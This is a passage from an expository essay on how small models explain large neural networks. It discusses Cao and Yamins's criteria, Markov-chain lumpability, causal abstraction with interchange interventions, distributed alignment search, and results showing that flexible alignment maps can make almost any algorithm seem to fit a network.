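Cao and Yamins first require that a model be runnable. It must take the same kind of input as the system it explains and produce the behaviour in question on new examples. A diagram with one box for each brain area would fail, because nobody could run it on the pixels of a photograph. Testing on new examples also excludes models that only summarise existing data. They see the requirement as a check on abstraction, because a model that runs successfully has probably not left out anything the behaviour depends on.

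They also require the model's internal states to match the brain's, but only as closely as one brain matches another. No two monkeys have the same neurons. For the higher visual areas, researchers usually assume that they can predict a neuron in one animal from a weighted sum of neurons in the same area of another:

nᵢᵀ(x) = Σⱼ aⱼᵢ nⱼˢ(x).

Here nᵢᵀ(x) is the response of neuron i in monkey T to image x, the sum runs over the neurons of monkey S, and the weights aⱼᵢ are the same for every image. Cao and Yamins say that a model may use the same kind of translation, but no more powerful one, to predict a monkey's neurons. If the model predicts them as well as another monkey's neurons do, it is unreasonable to require more accurate predictions.

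This rules out some models with perfect outputs. A network with a single enormous layer can approximate anything that a network of many layers computes. But translating its states into those of a brain with several successive areas would take a transformation quite unlike the one that maps one monkey's brain states to another's, so the single-layer network fails as an explanation.

Cao and Yamins treat weighted sums as a provisional choice of translation. In the retina, cells may correspond almost one to one between animals. In higher areas, weighted sums are probably too permissive, because they can change the share of neurons that respond to faces, which is fairly stable across animals. As of 2021, no experiment had recorded enough neurons to settle which translations the population requires.

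A natural population for a trained language model would be networks with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. A small model would then have to match the target network only in the respects that these networks share. This extends Cao and Yamins's proposal, but it would limit the alignment map in a way that does not depend on the researcher's preferences.

Suzuki and Sugawara (2026), in *Large Language Models as Modal Models in Linguistics*, use 3M++ to separate two kinds of explanation. A how-possibly explanation shows that something could come about in a certain way, and a how-actually explanation identifies how it does. Their example of a how-possibly explanation is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of counters on a grid move until, say, a third of their neighbours are of their own kind, and separate neighbourhoods form. The model shows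 that segregation does not require strong prejudice, but it doesn't show what divided any actual city. Suzuki and Sugawara think language models can inform theories of human language in a similar way, for instance by learning a pattern without an inborn constraint that is necessary according to a theory. To explain how people actually process language, the models would have to satisfy 3M++, and Suzuki and Sugawara conclude that current ones do not.

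Their minimal models are weaker than those of Batterman and Rice, who require proof that the model and its target belong to the same class. Without that proof, a model whose parts match none of the target's shows only what is possible.

### Do hard tasks leave few solutions?

Cao and Yamins also argue that when a task is hard enough, a model that can do it may match the system's structure with little extra effort. Many more networks can tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background than can sort photographs into 1,000 categories. If a harder task is one whose solutions all solve the easier task too, it cannot have more solutions than the easier task. Two systems that both succeed at a hard task are therefore more likely to work alike. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle and admit that it is a tautology.

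According to the principle, hard tasks have fewer solutions, but those solutions need not resemble each other. M and M\* both solve the pairs task perfectly, and anyone can turn one solution into many by adding idle parts. The argument therefore requires a limit on the size of solutions as well as a hard task.

In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) turned the idea into theorems about two networks with similar layered designs. They call two layers weakly aligned if weighted sums plus constants can convert one network's values into the other's. The layers are strongly aligned if each neuron in one has its own counterpart in the other, up to rescaling. They prove that if the networks are weakly aligned at two successive layers, they must be strongly aligned at the earlier layer for every neuron the task uses.

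The reason is the step that replaces negative values with zero. Suppose two neurons in one network compute x and y, and two in the other compute x + y and x − y. Before that step, weighted sums of either pair give the other. After it, the first network's outputs bend where x = 0 and y = 0, while the second's bend where x + y = 0 and x − y = 0. Weighted sums can't move these bends, so the next layers can match only if the neurons already did, assuming that the inputs cross the bends and later layers use the results.

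If a layer of the first network has d neurons, and any network of that design must use at least m of them in this way to solve the task, the theorem guarantees that at least m/d of the layer's neurons have exact counterparts. For a layer of 1,000 neurons, the guaranteed share is 90 per cent if the task requires 900 of them, but only 5 per cent if it requires 50. Yamins and Nayebi also prove that, for small enough networks on hard enough tasks, weak alignment at the last layer extends to all the earlier ones. They conclude that the choice between loose and strict standards hardly matters for hard tasks, because good performance leads to a strict match.

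That conclusion depends on the networks having little spare capacity. It also concerns two networks with the same architecture, whereas a short algorithm or a single equation has no layers to align. The theorems give some reason to expect that a structure found in one compact network will recur in another, but they do not show that a much smaller model with the right outputs has parts that match the network's.

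### A mechanistic standard for trained networks

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply the mechanists' standard directly to target networks. Mechanistic interpretability, as they define it, seeks explanations with four properties:

- model-level: they concern the network itself, not a larger product built around it;
- ontic: they refer to things that really exist in the network;
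- causal-mechanistic: they trace the steps from cause to effect without gaps;
- falsifiable: evidence could show them to be wrong.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi separate such explanations from statistical correlations, general laws and accounts of what something is for. They also class some existing work on the "efficiency" of circuits as not ontic, because it relies on a hypothetical quantity. The canonical neuron equation would presumably fall outside their definition for similar reasons. They don't call such work useless, though. Their definition marks out a field of research and doesn't prove that all explanation requires a structural match.

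The philosopher Jacqueline Harding gives three criteria for when activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and changing the activations must be able to mislead the network. M\*'s idle record carries information about the first pair, but M\* never uses it, so the record fails the second criterion.

Their standard for a whole explanation is explanatory faithfulness, which is how closely the intermediate activations it implies at each layer match the network's over some range of inputs. This is far stricter than Kaplan's relaxed requirement of one matching variable. By the stricter standard, M would count as faithful to the first layer of the network trained on the pairs task, but not to the whole network.

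An algorithm like M specifies no activations, so comparing it with a network layer by layer requires an alignment map. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) counts the map as part of the explanation, the "where" that goes with the algorithm's "what". Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition does not specify which mappings are allowed or how close a match must be. They accept that anyone interpreting a network must always choose a level of precision and a way to measure it, and that the choice depends on the interpreter's goals. So even this strict standard does not by itself settle whether a particular small model matches.

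Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to compress. Compression leaves things out, but a causal chain without gaps must include every step. The two demands are compatible only if the network's many small operations group into a few larger steps that the explanation can include in full.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that a network that has learned to generalise already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, and they argue that this explanation is unique. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects a similar inference about brains. A computational description that maps faithfully onto a mechanism may be especially apt, but this does not show that the mechanism performs that computation independently of how an observer describes it. If that is right, a good match between a model and a network is evidence about the network's causal structure, but not evidence that the network contains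 one true algorithm.

The last commitment is that humans can understand most or all of a network's important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture this but offer no argument for it. They also consider the possibility that networks rely on "alien concepts", which matter to their behaviour but which humans cannot understand. A small model that matched such a network's structure would be unintelligible to us, even if a short law predicted what the network does.

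## When must a small model's predictions agree with the large system's?

Under Hertz's requirement, T(E(s)) = E(N(s)), translating a state s of the large system with E and then applying the small model's rule T must give the same result as letting the large system run, N, and then translating. His theorem guarantees this for models that keep all the system's degrees of freedom. Most small models group many detailed states into one, so there may be no rule T that satisfies the equation.

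T's only input is the group, so it must predict the same result for every state in that group. A suitable T therefore exists exactly when any two states that start a step in the same group also end it in the same group as each other. Suppose the step is to square a whole number. Grouping numbers by their last digit works, because the last digit of a number determines the last digit of its square. For example, any number that ends in 3 has a square that ends in 9. Grouping them by their first digit doesn't work, since 12 and 19 both start with 1 but their squares, 144 and 361, start with different digits.

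The theory of Markov chains extends this condition to systems that change at random. Causal abstraction extends it to systems that someone intervenes on.

### Merging the states of a Markov chain

A Markov chain moves between states at random, with probabilities that depend only on its present state. Here is one with three states:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
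| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

B and C behave differently, but each has a 0.2 chance of moving to A. Merging them into a group G gives a chain with two states, A and G. From A, the chain moves to G with probability 0.5, and from G it moves to A with probability 0.2. Otherwise it stays in the same state.

Both chains give a 0.35 chance that a system starting in A is in A two steps later. In the full chain, the system can stay at A (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25), go through B (0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05) or go through C (also 0.05). In the merged chain, it can stay at A (0.25) or go through G (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). The chains agree over any number of steps, and in the long run both spend two sevenths of the time in A.

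John Kemeny and Laurie Snell stated the general condition in their 1960 book on Markov chains, and *Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) restates it. For every pair of groups of states, every state in the first must have the same total probability of moving into the second. A chain that meets this condition is called lumpable. Most groupings fail it, and *Characterization of Exponential Families of Lumpable Stochastic Matrices* (2024) notes that merging states typically destroys the Markov property.

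If C's probabilities change to 0.4 for A, 0.6 for B and 0 for C, no two-state chain can match the system. A system that starts in A is then in A with probability 0.5 after one step, 0.40 after two and 0.37 after three. To match the first figure, a two-state chain must stay at A with probability 0.5. To match the second, it must move from G to A with probability 0.3, since 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.40. Its third figure is then 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38, not 0.37.

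This happens because the mix of states inside the group changes. After one step, the system is equally likely to be in B or C. After two, the probabilities are 0.35 for B and 0.25 for C. Because B returns to A less often than C does, the group's chance of returning to A falls from 0.3 to about 0.28. The merged description leaves out the split between B and C, which is needed to predict this drop.

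In a third version of the chain, C moves to A with probability 0.4, moves to B with 0.4 and stays at C with 0.2. If the system starts in A, it is always equally likely to be in B or C, so a two-state chain in which G moves to A with probability 0.3 is right at every step. But if someone places the system in B, its chance of moving to A next is 0.2, not 0.3. *State symmetries in matrices and vectors on finite state spaces* calls a chain weakly lumpable if merging states works for at least one starting distribution, and strongly lumpable if it works for all of them with the same transition probabilities. According to *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026), only strong lumpability guarantees that the merged process is a Markov chain wherever the system starts. A small model can therefore correctly predict a system that is left alone and still be wrong after an intervention.

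### When a higher level has laws of its own

*Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) uses these ideas to specify when a simplified description of a system obeys laws of its own. It compares a computer program with the hardware that runs it. The command c = a + b sets c according to the values of a and b, whatever the electrons in the transistors are doing.

They call a simplified level informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the full detailed past does. They call it causally closed if every difference in the detailed past that matters to the level's future is visible at that level. They prove the two properties equivalent. The merged chain from the table has both, but the weakly lumpable chain has neither, because knowing whether the system is in B or C changes the prediction from 0.3 to the correct 0.2 or 0.4. That chain has only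 a weaker property, computational closure, which requires the best predictive model of the simplified process to be a simplification of the best predictive model of the detailed one.

One of their examples is the Ehrenfest model of a gas in two connected chambers. At each step, the model picks one of n molecules at random and moves it to the other chamber with probability q. If z molecules are in the first chamber, z falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities are the same whichever molecules are there, so the chain is strongly lumpable. With 40 molecules, the merged chain has 41 states, one for each possible count, instead of more than a trillion arrangements, and it predicts the count just as accurately. Hertz's definition of a dynamical model rules out this kind of compression.

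A simplified quantity need not belong to any particular part of the system. Rosas and colleagues also describe a ring of cells, each holding 0 or 1. At each step, a cell becomes 1 if the sum of its own value and its two neighbours' values is odd, and 0 otherwise. Each old value enters three of these sums, and adding a number three times has the same effect on whether a total is odd or even as adding it once. Whether the ring has an odd or even number of 1s therefore never changes, so it is perfectly predictable for any number of cells, although changing any one cell reverses it.

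A small model can agree exactly with the large system and still be useless. For example, merging all the system's states into one produces a model that is never wrong, because it predicts nothing. Anyone who requires exact agreement must therefore also specify what the model should predict.

### Agreement under intervention

A small model of a network usually has several variables, and researchers want to know whether each one plays the role the model gives it. Geiger and colleagues use causal models to define the agreement they need in their account of computational explanation.

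A causal model is a set of variables, each with a set of possible values and a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of other variables. The procedure M for the pairs task can be written as a causal model with four inputs, A₁ to A₄, and three other variables, B₁, B₂ and C. B₁ is 1 if A₁ = A₂ and 0 otherwise, B₂ does the same for A₃ and A₄, and C is 1, meaning "yes", if B₁ = B₂. A network is also a causal model, in which each neuron is a variable and the neuron's weights determine its mechanism.

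The simplest kind of intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. If we hold B₂ at 1, it no longer depends on A₃ and A₄, but C still depends on B₂.

Let L be the large model and H the small one. An exact transformation consists of two maps. The map τ translates values of L's variables into values of H's, and ω translates interventions on L into interventions on H. They must satisfy

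τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω translates. Here Lᵢ is L after the intervention, and Run gives the values of all the variables. Intervening on the network, running it and translating the result must match translating the intervention and running the small model. The equation has the same form as Hertz's, with interventions in place of the passage of time. The maps may leave some of L's states and interventions untranslated, but they must reach every state of H and every intervention on H that the comparison includes.

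How much this proves depends on which interventions ω covers. If H has only an input and an output, and the only interventions set the input, an exact transformation means only that the outputs agree.

A constructive abstraction is an exact transformation in which each variable of H has its own group of variables in L. The groups do not overlap, and each has a function that turns its values into a value of the corresponding H variable. Some of L's variables may belong to no group. *Causal Abstraction* shows that three operations are enough to build any such correspondence:

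- dropping variables from L;
- merging several variables into one;
- merging several values of a variable into one.

Merging values can go wrong in the same way as merging states. If X is 0 or 1 and Y = X + 2, a model that merges the two values of X cannot determine whether Y is 2 or 3. Values that the small model merges must have the same effect on everything else it keeps.

### The pairs network, step by step

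The hand-wired network for the pairs task satisfies this definition, with M as the small model. The network has thirteen variables: four inputs, two layers of four neurons, and an output. In the first layer, h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) compare the first pair, and h₃ and h₄ do the same for the second pair.

The second layer contains

k₁ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = max(0, h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = h₁ + h₂, k₄ = h₃ + h₄,

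and the output is

y = max(0, k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄).

The network's answer is "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if y is positive. For inputs of 0 and 1, h₁ + h₂ is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, and h₃ + h₄ does the same for the second pair. If exactly one pair matches, y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. Otherwise it is 0.

At least one version of Geiger and colleagues' paper gives the last two weights as +0.99, which must be a mistake. With that sign, the input (1, 0, 1, 0) gives y = 1.98, so the network would answer "no" even though neither pair matches. *Causal Abstraction* subtracts the corresponding terms in its formula for a larger version of the network. The subtraction isn't needed when every input is 0 or 1, but it matters when the objects in one pair can differ by more than those in the other. If the objects in one pair differ by 1 and those in the other by 3, k₁ + k₂ is 2, and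 subtracting 0.99 × 4 makes y 0.

As before, h₁ and h₂ together correspond to B₁, which is 1 when h₁ and h₂ are equal, and h₃ and h₄ correspond to B₂ in the same way. Each input corresponds to its counterpart in M, and y corresponds to C.

The test is an interchange intervention, the kind of swap described earlier for the trained network. The input that the model is processing is the base, and the one that supplies the values is the source. Take (1, 1, 1, 0) as the base and (0, 1, 1, 1) as the source, and copy h₁ and h₂:

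| Run | h₁ to h₄ | k₁ to k₄ | y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Source (0, 1, 1, 1) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Base with the source's h₁ and h₂ | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |

In M, the swap changes B₁ from "same" to "different". B₂ is already "different", so M's answer also changes to "yes". The answer on both original inputs is "no", so the swap cannot have just copied the source's answer.

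Every such swap succeeds. With inputs of 0 and 1, each pair of first-layer neurons can hold only (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), so any swap of whole pairs leaves the layer in one of nine states. Everything after that layer depends only on h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄. Each sum is 0 when the two neurons are equal and 1 when they aren't, so the two sums carry the same information as B₁ and B₂.

The agreement doesn't extend to every value someone might give the neurons. Suppose a researcher sets h₁ and h₂ both to 1, which no input of 0s and 1s can do, while the second pair matches. The two neurons are equal, so the rule for B₁ translates them as "same", and M answers "yes". But h₁ + h₂ is 2, y is 0.02, and the network answers "no". *Causal Abstraction* avoids this problem by leaving the translation undefined for internal values that no input produces. Copying a single neuron can also cause the problem, because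 B₁ corresponds to the two neurons together and not to either one alone. If the source's first pair is (1, 0) and the base's is (0, 1), copying only h₁ sets both neurons to 1.

### Why trained networks need a translation first

The hand-wired network keeps M's two records in separate neurons. Training doesn't particularly tend to produce this separation, and a trained network may spread several records over the same neurons.

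A two-neuron example from Geiger and colleagues, who developed the search method described below, shows how this can mislead a researcher. The network has to say whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are both 1. Its two neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h₁ = x₁ cos 20° − x₂ sin 20°, h₂ = x₁ sin 20° + x₂ cos 20°.

The answer is "yes" if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1.8. This is correct on all four inputs. The obvious small model stores each input in its own variable, then checks whether both are 1.

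With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, copying the small model's first variable gives it two 1s, so its answer changes to "yes". If we copy h₁ in the network, h₁ becomes 0.60 while h₂ stays at 0.94. The sum is 1.54 and the answer remains "no", so the small model seems to be wrong about the network.

Rotating the two activations back by 20 degrees gives new coordinates equal to x₁ and x₂. If we copy the first coordinate and then return to the original neurons, h₁ is 0.60 and h₂ is 1.28. Their sum is 1.88, and the answer is "yes", as the small model predicts. The small model's variables did correspond to variables in the network, but each of those was a direction in the space of activations rather than a neuron.

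Geiger, Harding and Icard allow for this by adding a translation before the grouping. A translation is a reversible function from the network's variables to a new set, so it loses no information. They propose that a network carries out an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some suitable translation of the network.

Setting one of the new variables generally means changing several neurons in a coordinated way. *Causal Abstraction* counts such operations as setting variables only if they obey the same algebraic laws as ordinary interventions. In particular, setting two different variables must give the same result in either order, and setting the same variable twice must have the same effect as the later setting alone. Operations that each fix one digit of a stored number obey both laws, so the digits count as separate variables even though the system stores the whole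 number in a single variable. Reversing a yes-or-no value breaks the second law, because reversing it twice restores the original value.

A rotation was enough for the trained pairs network. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that much research on language models likewise assumes that linear translations, such as rotations, will reveal the relevant variables. They knew of no causal variable in a pretrained language model that required a non-linear translation, but small networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols do require one. These networks store which symbol occurred in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's size. The choice of permitted translations matters because Sutter and colleagues have proved that, without any restriction, almost any network counts as carrying out any algorithm that gives the right outputs.

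### Searching for the rotation

In the two-neuron example, the right rotation is obvious from the weights. Distributed alignment search finds one for a trained network by trial and correction:

1. Choose a small model, a layer of the network, and a number of directions for each of the small model's variables. Start with an arbitrary rotation of the layer.
2. Run the network on a base input and one or more source inputs. Rotate the layer's activations, replace the chosen coordinates of the base with those of the sources, and rotate back. Let the rest of the network run.
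3. Make the corresponding swap in the small model and compare the two answers.
4. Adjust the rotation slightly so that the network gives more probability to the small model's answer. Repeat with many other inputs.

Training changes only the alignment, as *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) also emphasises. The network's weights and the small model's rules stay fixed.

For the trained pairs network, the search produced the 100 per cent agreement with M reported earlier. To check whether the record for the first pair was merely a copy of the objects themselves, the team looked for a second rotation that would isolate the first object's identity within that record. Agreement stayed at about 50 per cent, which is chance, so the network seemed to store the relation between the objects.

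In a language task, BERT, an early transformer, judged whether one sentence made another true. The sentences differed in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car", and a "not" in both sentences reversed the answer. The small model recorded whether one word implied the other and whether there was a negation. It reached 100 per cent agreement in BERT's ninth layer, with 256 directions for each record. But this time a second rotation could split the record of the relation into records of the two words, with agreement of 97 to 98 per cent. Copying both words also copies the relation between them, so the perfect agreement did not show whether BERT had worked out the relation by that layer or had only stored the two words.

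The search can also find agreement in networks that have learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues applied it to untrained networks with random weights, which performed the pairs task only at chance level. No rotation raised the agreement in small networks, but the search found rotations that did when the layer was far larger than the 16 numbers in the input. The team treated the experiment as a check that the method cannot construct new behaviour from random structure. The result also suggests that findings from very wide layers need a comparison with an untrained network of the same size.

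*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) credits a 2023 study by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues with extending the method to large language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies it to a Llama model and concludes that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about concepts that repeat in a cycle. Its version of the method learns only the few directions that are supposed to carry a variable, instead of a rotation of the whole layer. The researcher still has to decide where to look, which can mean running a separate search at many places in the network, according to *PLOT* (2026). *PLOT* proposes narrowing the choice by first matching the effects of intervening on the small model's variables with the effects of intervening at candidate places.

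### Scoring partial agreement

Exact agreement is rare in networks trained on complicated tasks, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps after which the network and the small model give the same answer. If the base and source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing and the score is ordinary output agreement. The score compares only final answers, whereas an exact transformation requires all the translated variables to match.

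*Causal Abstraction* allows many ways to score how closely a small model agrees with a large system. A researcher chooses how to measure the difference between two results, how often each intervention comes up, and how to summarise the differences. The same model can look better or worse depending on these choices. Suppose a large system gives the last digit of the sum of two whole numbers, while a small model adds their last digits but does not drop the ten when there is a carry. For 7 and 8, the system gives 5 and the model gives 15. Across the 100 possible pairs of last digits, 45 produce a carry, so the model is exactly right 55 per cent of the time. Its average error is 4.5 and its largest is 10. A safety engineer might care most about the largest error, which the average does not show.

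### Which parts have to correspond?

In a constructive abstraction, each of the small model's variables must correspond to its own set of neurons or, after a translation, its own set of directions. Changing one set must have the effects that the small model predicts, while the other sets stay as they were. This requirement is a form of structural match as well as interventional agreement, because the small model's variables and the dependencies between them all have counterparts in the network.

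No individual component of the large network needs a counterpart in the small model. A neuron can carry part of a variable, as h₁ does, or parts of several, as each neuron in the rotated network does. The small model can also omit neurons that the computation depends on, as it omits the whole second layer of the pairs network. Kaplan and Craver's mapping requirement is compatible with this if a group of neurons, or a direction, counts as a component of the mechanism. If only individual neurons count, the small model would fail the requirement even though it agrees perfectly with the trained pairs network.

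## Does agreement under intervention single out one internal structure?

A successful alignment search shows that some alignment map makes a small model agree with a network under intervention. Another small model with different parts might pass the same test. How often this happens depends largely on which maps researchers allow. If they allow every map, the test excludes almost no small models.

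### The stone that runs every program

Philosophers raised this problem long before researchers searched networks for alignments. As Geiger and colleagues recount, Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 attacked the simple theory that a physical system carries out a computation as long as its states can be mapped to the computation's states in the right sequence.

Suppose a program passes through states A, B, A and C, one per second. A stone lying in the sun gets slightly warmer every second, so over the same time it passes through four physical states, s₁ to s₄. If A stands for "s₁ or s₃", B for s₂ and C for s₄, the stone also goes through A, B, A and C. With another mapping, it runs any other four-step program. A theory on which a stone runs every program can't explain what is special about a computer or a brain.

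David Chalmers replied in 1996 with a stricter theory. The mapping must also hold for what the system would have done in other circumstances, and the mapping for the stone doesn't cover what would have happened if the program had started in B. Chalmers also required the computation's state to have several components, each mapped to its own part of the physical system, with causal relations between those parts that mirror the computation. To carry out M, the procedure for the pairs task that records whether each pair matches, a system would need a separate part for each record.

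Causal abstraction covers interventions and gives each variable of the small model its own neurons or directions. Philosophers had generally assumed that requirements like these would settle the argument.

### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that the argument survives if the alignment map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

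- the possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all strings of text can;
- different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer;
- for every layer and every possible answer, some setting of the layer's activations makes the rest of the network give that answer;
- the network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer;
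- the network solves the task.

None of these five conditions is far-fetched for a language model. Sutter and colleagues prove that the second holds almost surely for a transformer with random starting weights, if we ignore rounding. When all five hold, any algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for interventions that copy in values from runs on other inputs.

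The proof builds the map by hand. With M as the algorithm and three positions in the translated layer, it goes roughly like this:

1. Number the inputs. Say (A, A, B, B) is number 1 and (A, B, C, C) is number 2. Translate the activations that each input produces into a list that repeats its number, so the two inputs become 1, 1, 1 and 2, 2, 2.
2. Let the first position stand for M's record of the first pair and the second for its record of the second pair. Anyone who reads a 2 in the first position can look up input 2 and see that its first pair is "different".
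3. Run input 1 and copy in the first position from input 2. The result is 2, 1, 1. No input produces this list, so the map's builder is free to decide which activations it stands for. According to M, the first pair is now "different" and the second is still "same", so the answer should be "no". The builder picks some activations from which the rest of the network answers "no".
4. Do the same for every other mixed list, with different activations each time so that the map stays reversible. Then go on to the next layer.

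The spare position keeps the number of the original input even when a swap overwrites every other position. The builder always has enough suitable activations, because they form a larger infinity than the mixed lists do.

The finished map gives perfect agreement with M, but only because the builder worked out M's answer to every swap and wrote it into the map. The same method works for an algorithm that instead stores the first object's identity. Each variable has its own position and every swap gives the right result, so the map meets Chalmers's requirements as literally stated. The agreement shows only that the network already met the five assumptions.

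Sutter and colleagues compare the construction to an extreme form of overfitting, in which a model memorises its data. The theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from a limited number of examples, or that a learned map would work on new inputs. They ran experiments to find out how much of the problem appears in practice.

### Perfect agreement with untrained networks

The team repeated the search on the pairs task with three kinds of alignment map. The most restricted map selected whole neurons, and a more flexible one rotated the layer first, as in the original work. The most flexible was a multi-layer reversible neural network, which can be run backwards to recover its input exactly. The target networks had three layers of 16 neurons and were more than 99 per cent accurate.

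When the map was a rotation, agreement with M fell substantially by the third layer, as in earlier results. Agreement was close to perfect in all three layers when the map was a ten-layer reversible network. The earlier conclusion that the network has merged its two records by the third layer therefore holds only for records that a rotation can isolate.

Agreement did not improve for one candidate, the algorithm that stores the first object, and stayed at about 50 per cent, which is chance, whichever map was used. Further tests suggested that the activations still contained the object's identity, so the team suspects that its reversible networks were too small to use that information.

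The researchers then ran the search on networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. With the most flexible map, agreement with M still exceeded 80 per cent in the best of five runs. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task.

The result was even starker in language models, which had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The small model had one internal variable, which recorded whether the two names came in the same order the second time or in reverse, and it used this variable to choose the answer. The target networks were openly available language models from the Pythia family, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only those with 160 million or more learned the task. Yet with a reversible network as the map, agreement reached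 100 per cent in models of every size before any training. After training, it was somewhat lower in the two smallest models.

The alignment map had probably learned to do the task. An eight-layer map is itself a trained network. In every test, the activations pass through it, undergo the swap and pass back, and the search adjusts the map until the right name comes out. Even rotations sometimes scored higher than the language model's own accuracy, so they may also perform part of the task.

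Training did affect how simple the map could be. The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. Eight-layer maps gave nearly perfect agreement before, during and after this change. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect agreement only as training advanced. Rotations came close to perfect agreement only in the fully trained model, and their scores roughly followed the model's own performance.

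Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that the rotation detects something real and the eight-layer map does not, but say that they can't justify it formally. They call the problem the non-linear representation dilemma. The test is uninformative if the map is unrestricted, but limiting the map to rotations assumes something about how networks store information, which is part of what the test was supposed to discover.

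### Rotations can mislead too

Restricting the maps to rotations, or to only slightly more flexible maps, doesn't remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts with an imaginary language model that makes verbs agree with their subjects in number. An added neuron records whether the subject is male or female but has no outgoing connections. The neuron can't affect anything, so it would be wrong to say the model uses gender to choose between "is" and "are".

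A numerical example shows how a test can nevertheless support that claim. The new neuron's value, g, is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman". The model's position along the direction that controls the verb is n, and the model writes "is" when n is negative and "are" when n is positive. Both subjects are singular, so n is −1 for both. The test swaps the coordinate along the diagonal between g and n, which a rotation of 45 degrees isolates. The two runs differ by 4 in g and have the same n. Copying the diagonal coordinate from "woman" into "man" adds half of that difference to both g and n, so the state (g, n) moves from (−2, −1) to (0, 1) and the model writes "are". Gender now seems to control the verb, but the swap itself created that connection by changing n along with g.

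In *Parasite Features*, a parasite feature combines a direction that separates the inputs with an unrelated direction that moves the output. The paper proves that a linear map can exploit any such pair if the groups of inputs are far enough apart relative to the spread within each group. A similar theorem for rotations needs stricter conditions.

The team found an example that a researcher could easily have believed. Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion weights, adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy, and an obvious hypothesis is that it keeps a record of whether to carry a one. Earlier work had looked for this record with rotations and failed, but a rotation followed by an adjustable linear map on just two coordinates succeeded. For instance, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such interventions worked on sums that the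 search had not used.

Two further checks counted against the carry record. First, the direction that separated sums with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions could be aligned in a comparison case where the feature was real, namely whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. Second, when the team deleted the two coordinates, accuracy fell only to 98.8 per cent, compared with an average of 99.1 per cent when they deleted random pairs. The deletion result isn't conclusive, because later layers can sometimes make up for a deleted part. The model may also have a carry record in some form that these maps cannot capture. But the team could use the same separating direction to change answers by amounts other than ten, which a carry would not do.

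### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Maxime Méloux and his co-authors asked how many explanations of a network pass the usual tests. They used a network with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough that they could enumerate the candidate explanations. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1, then whether only the second is, and accept either.

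They tried two strategies that researchers use on larger networks. In one, they first searched for circuits by deleting every possible selection of neurons and connections, and kept the 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then counted the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logical steps consistent with their activations. There were about 536 per circuit on average, and 45,543 in all.

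The other strategy is to start from an algorithm and look for neurons that match its variables under interchange interventions. The team tested only two algorithms on this network and found that both could be placed with perfect agreement, in 159 ways altogether.

The 159 alignments matter more here than the larger total because they bear directly on interventional agreement. A circuit counts toward the larger total if it gives the right outputs on its own, so that total mostly shows how weak a test output agreement is, even when each neuron must also have a consistent interpretation. Some of the alignments differ only in where they place the same algorithm. The team counts these as conflicts, which is debatable because a network can store the same value in more than one place. But the two algorithms describe different steps, and the test did not distinguish between them.

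Larger networks had more explanations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first one. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one alignment, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. Networks that had to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four functions. This fits Cao and Yamins's premise that harder tasks leave fewer solutions, but the number of explanations did not fall to one.

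Nobody can enumerate all the explanations of a large language model. In the closest case the team tried, a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers alone. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in any of these experiments, because many were equally simple or differed by a single neuron.

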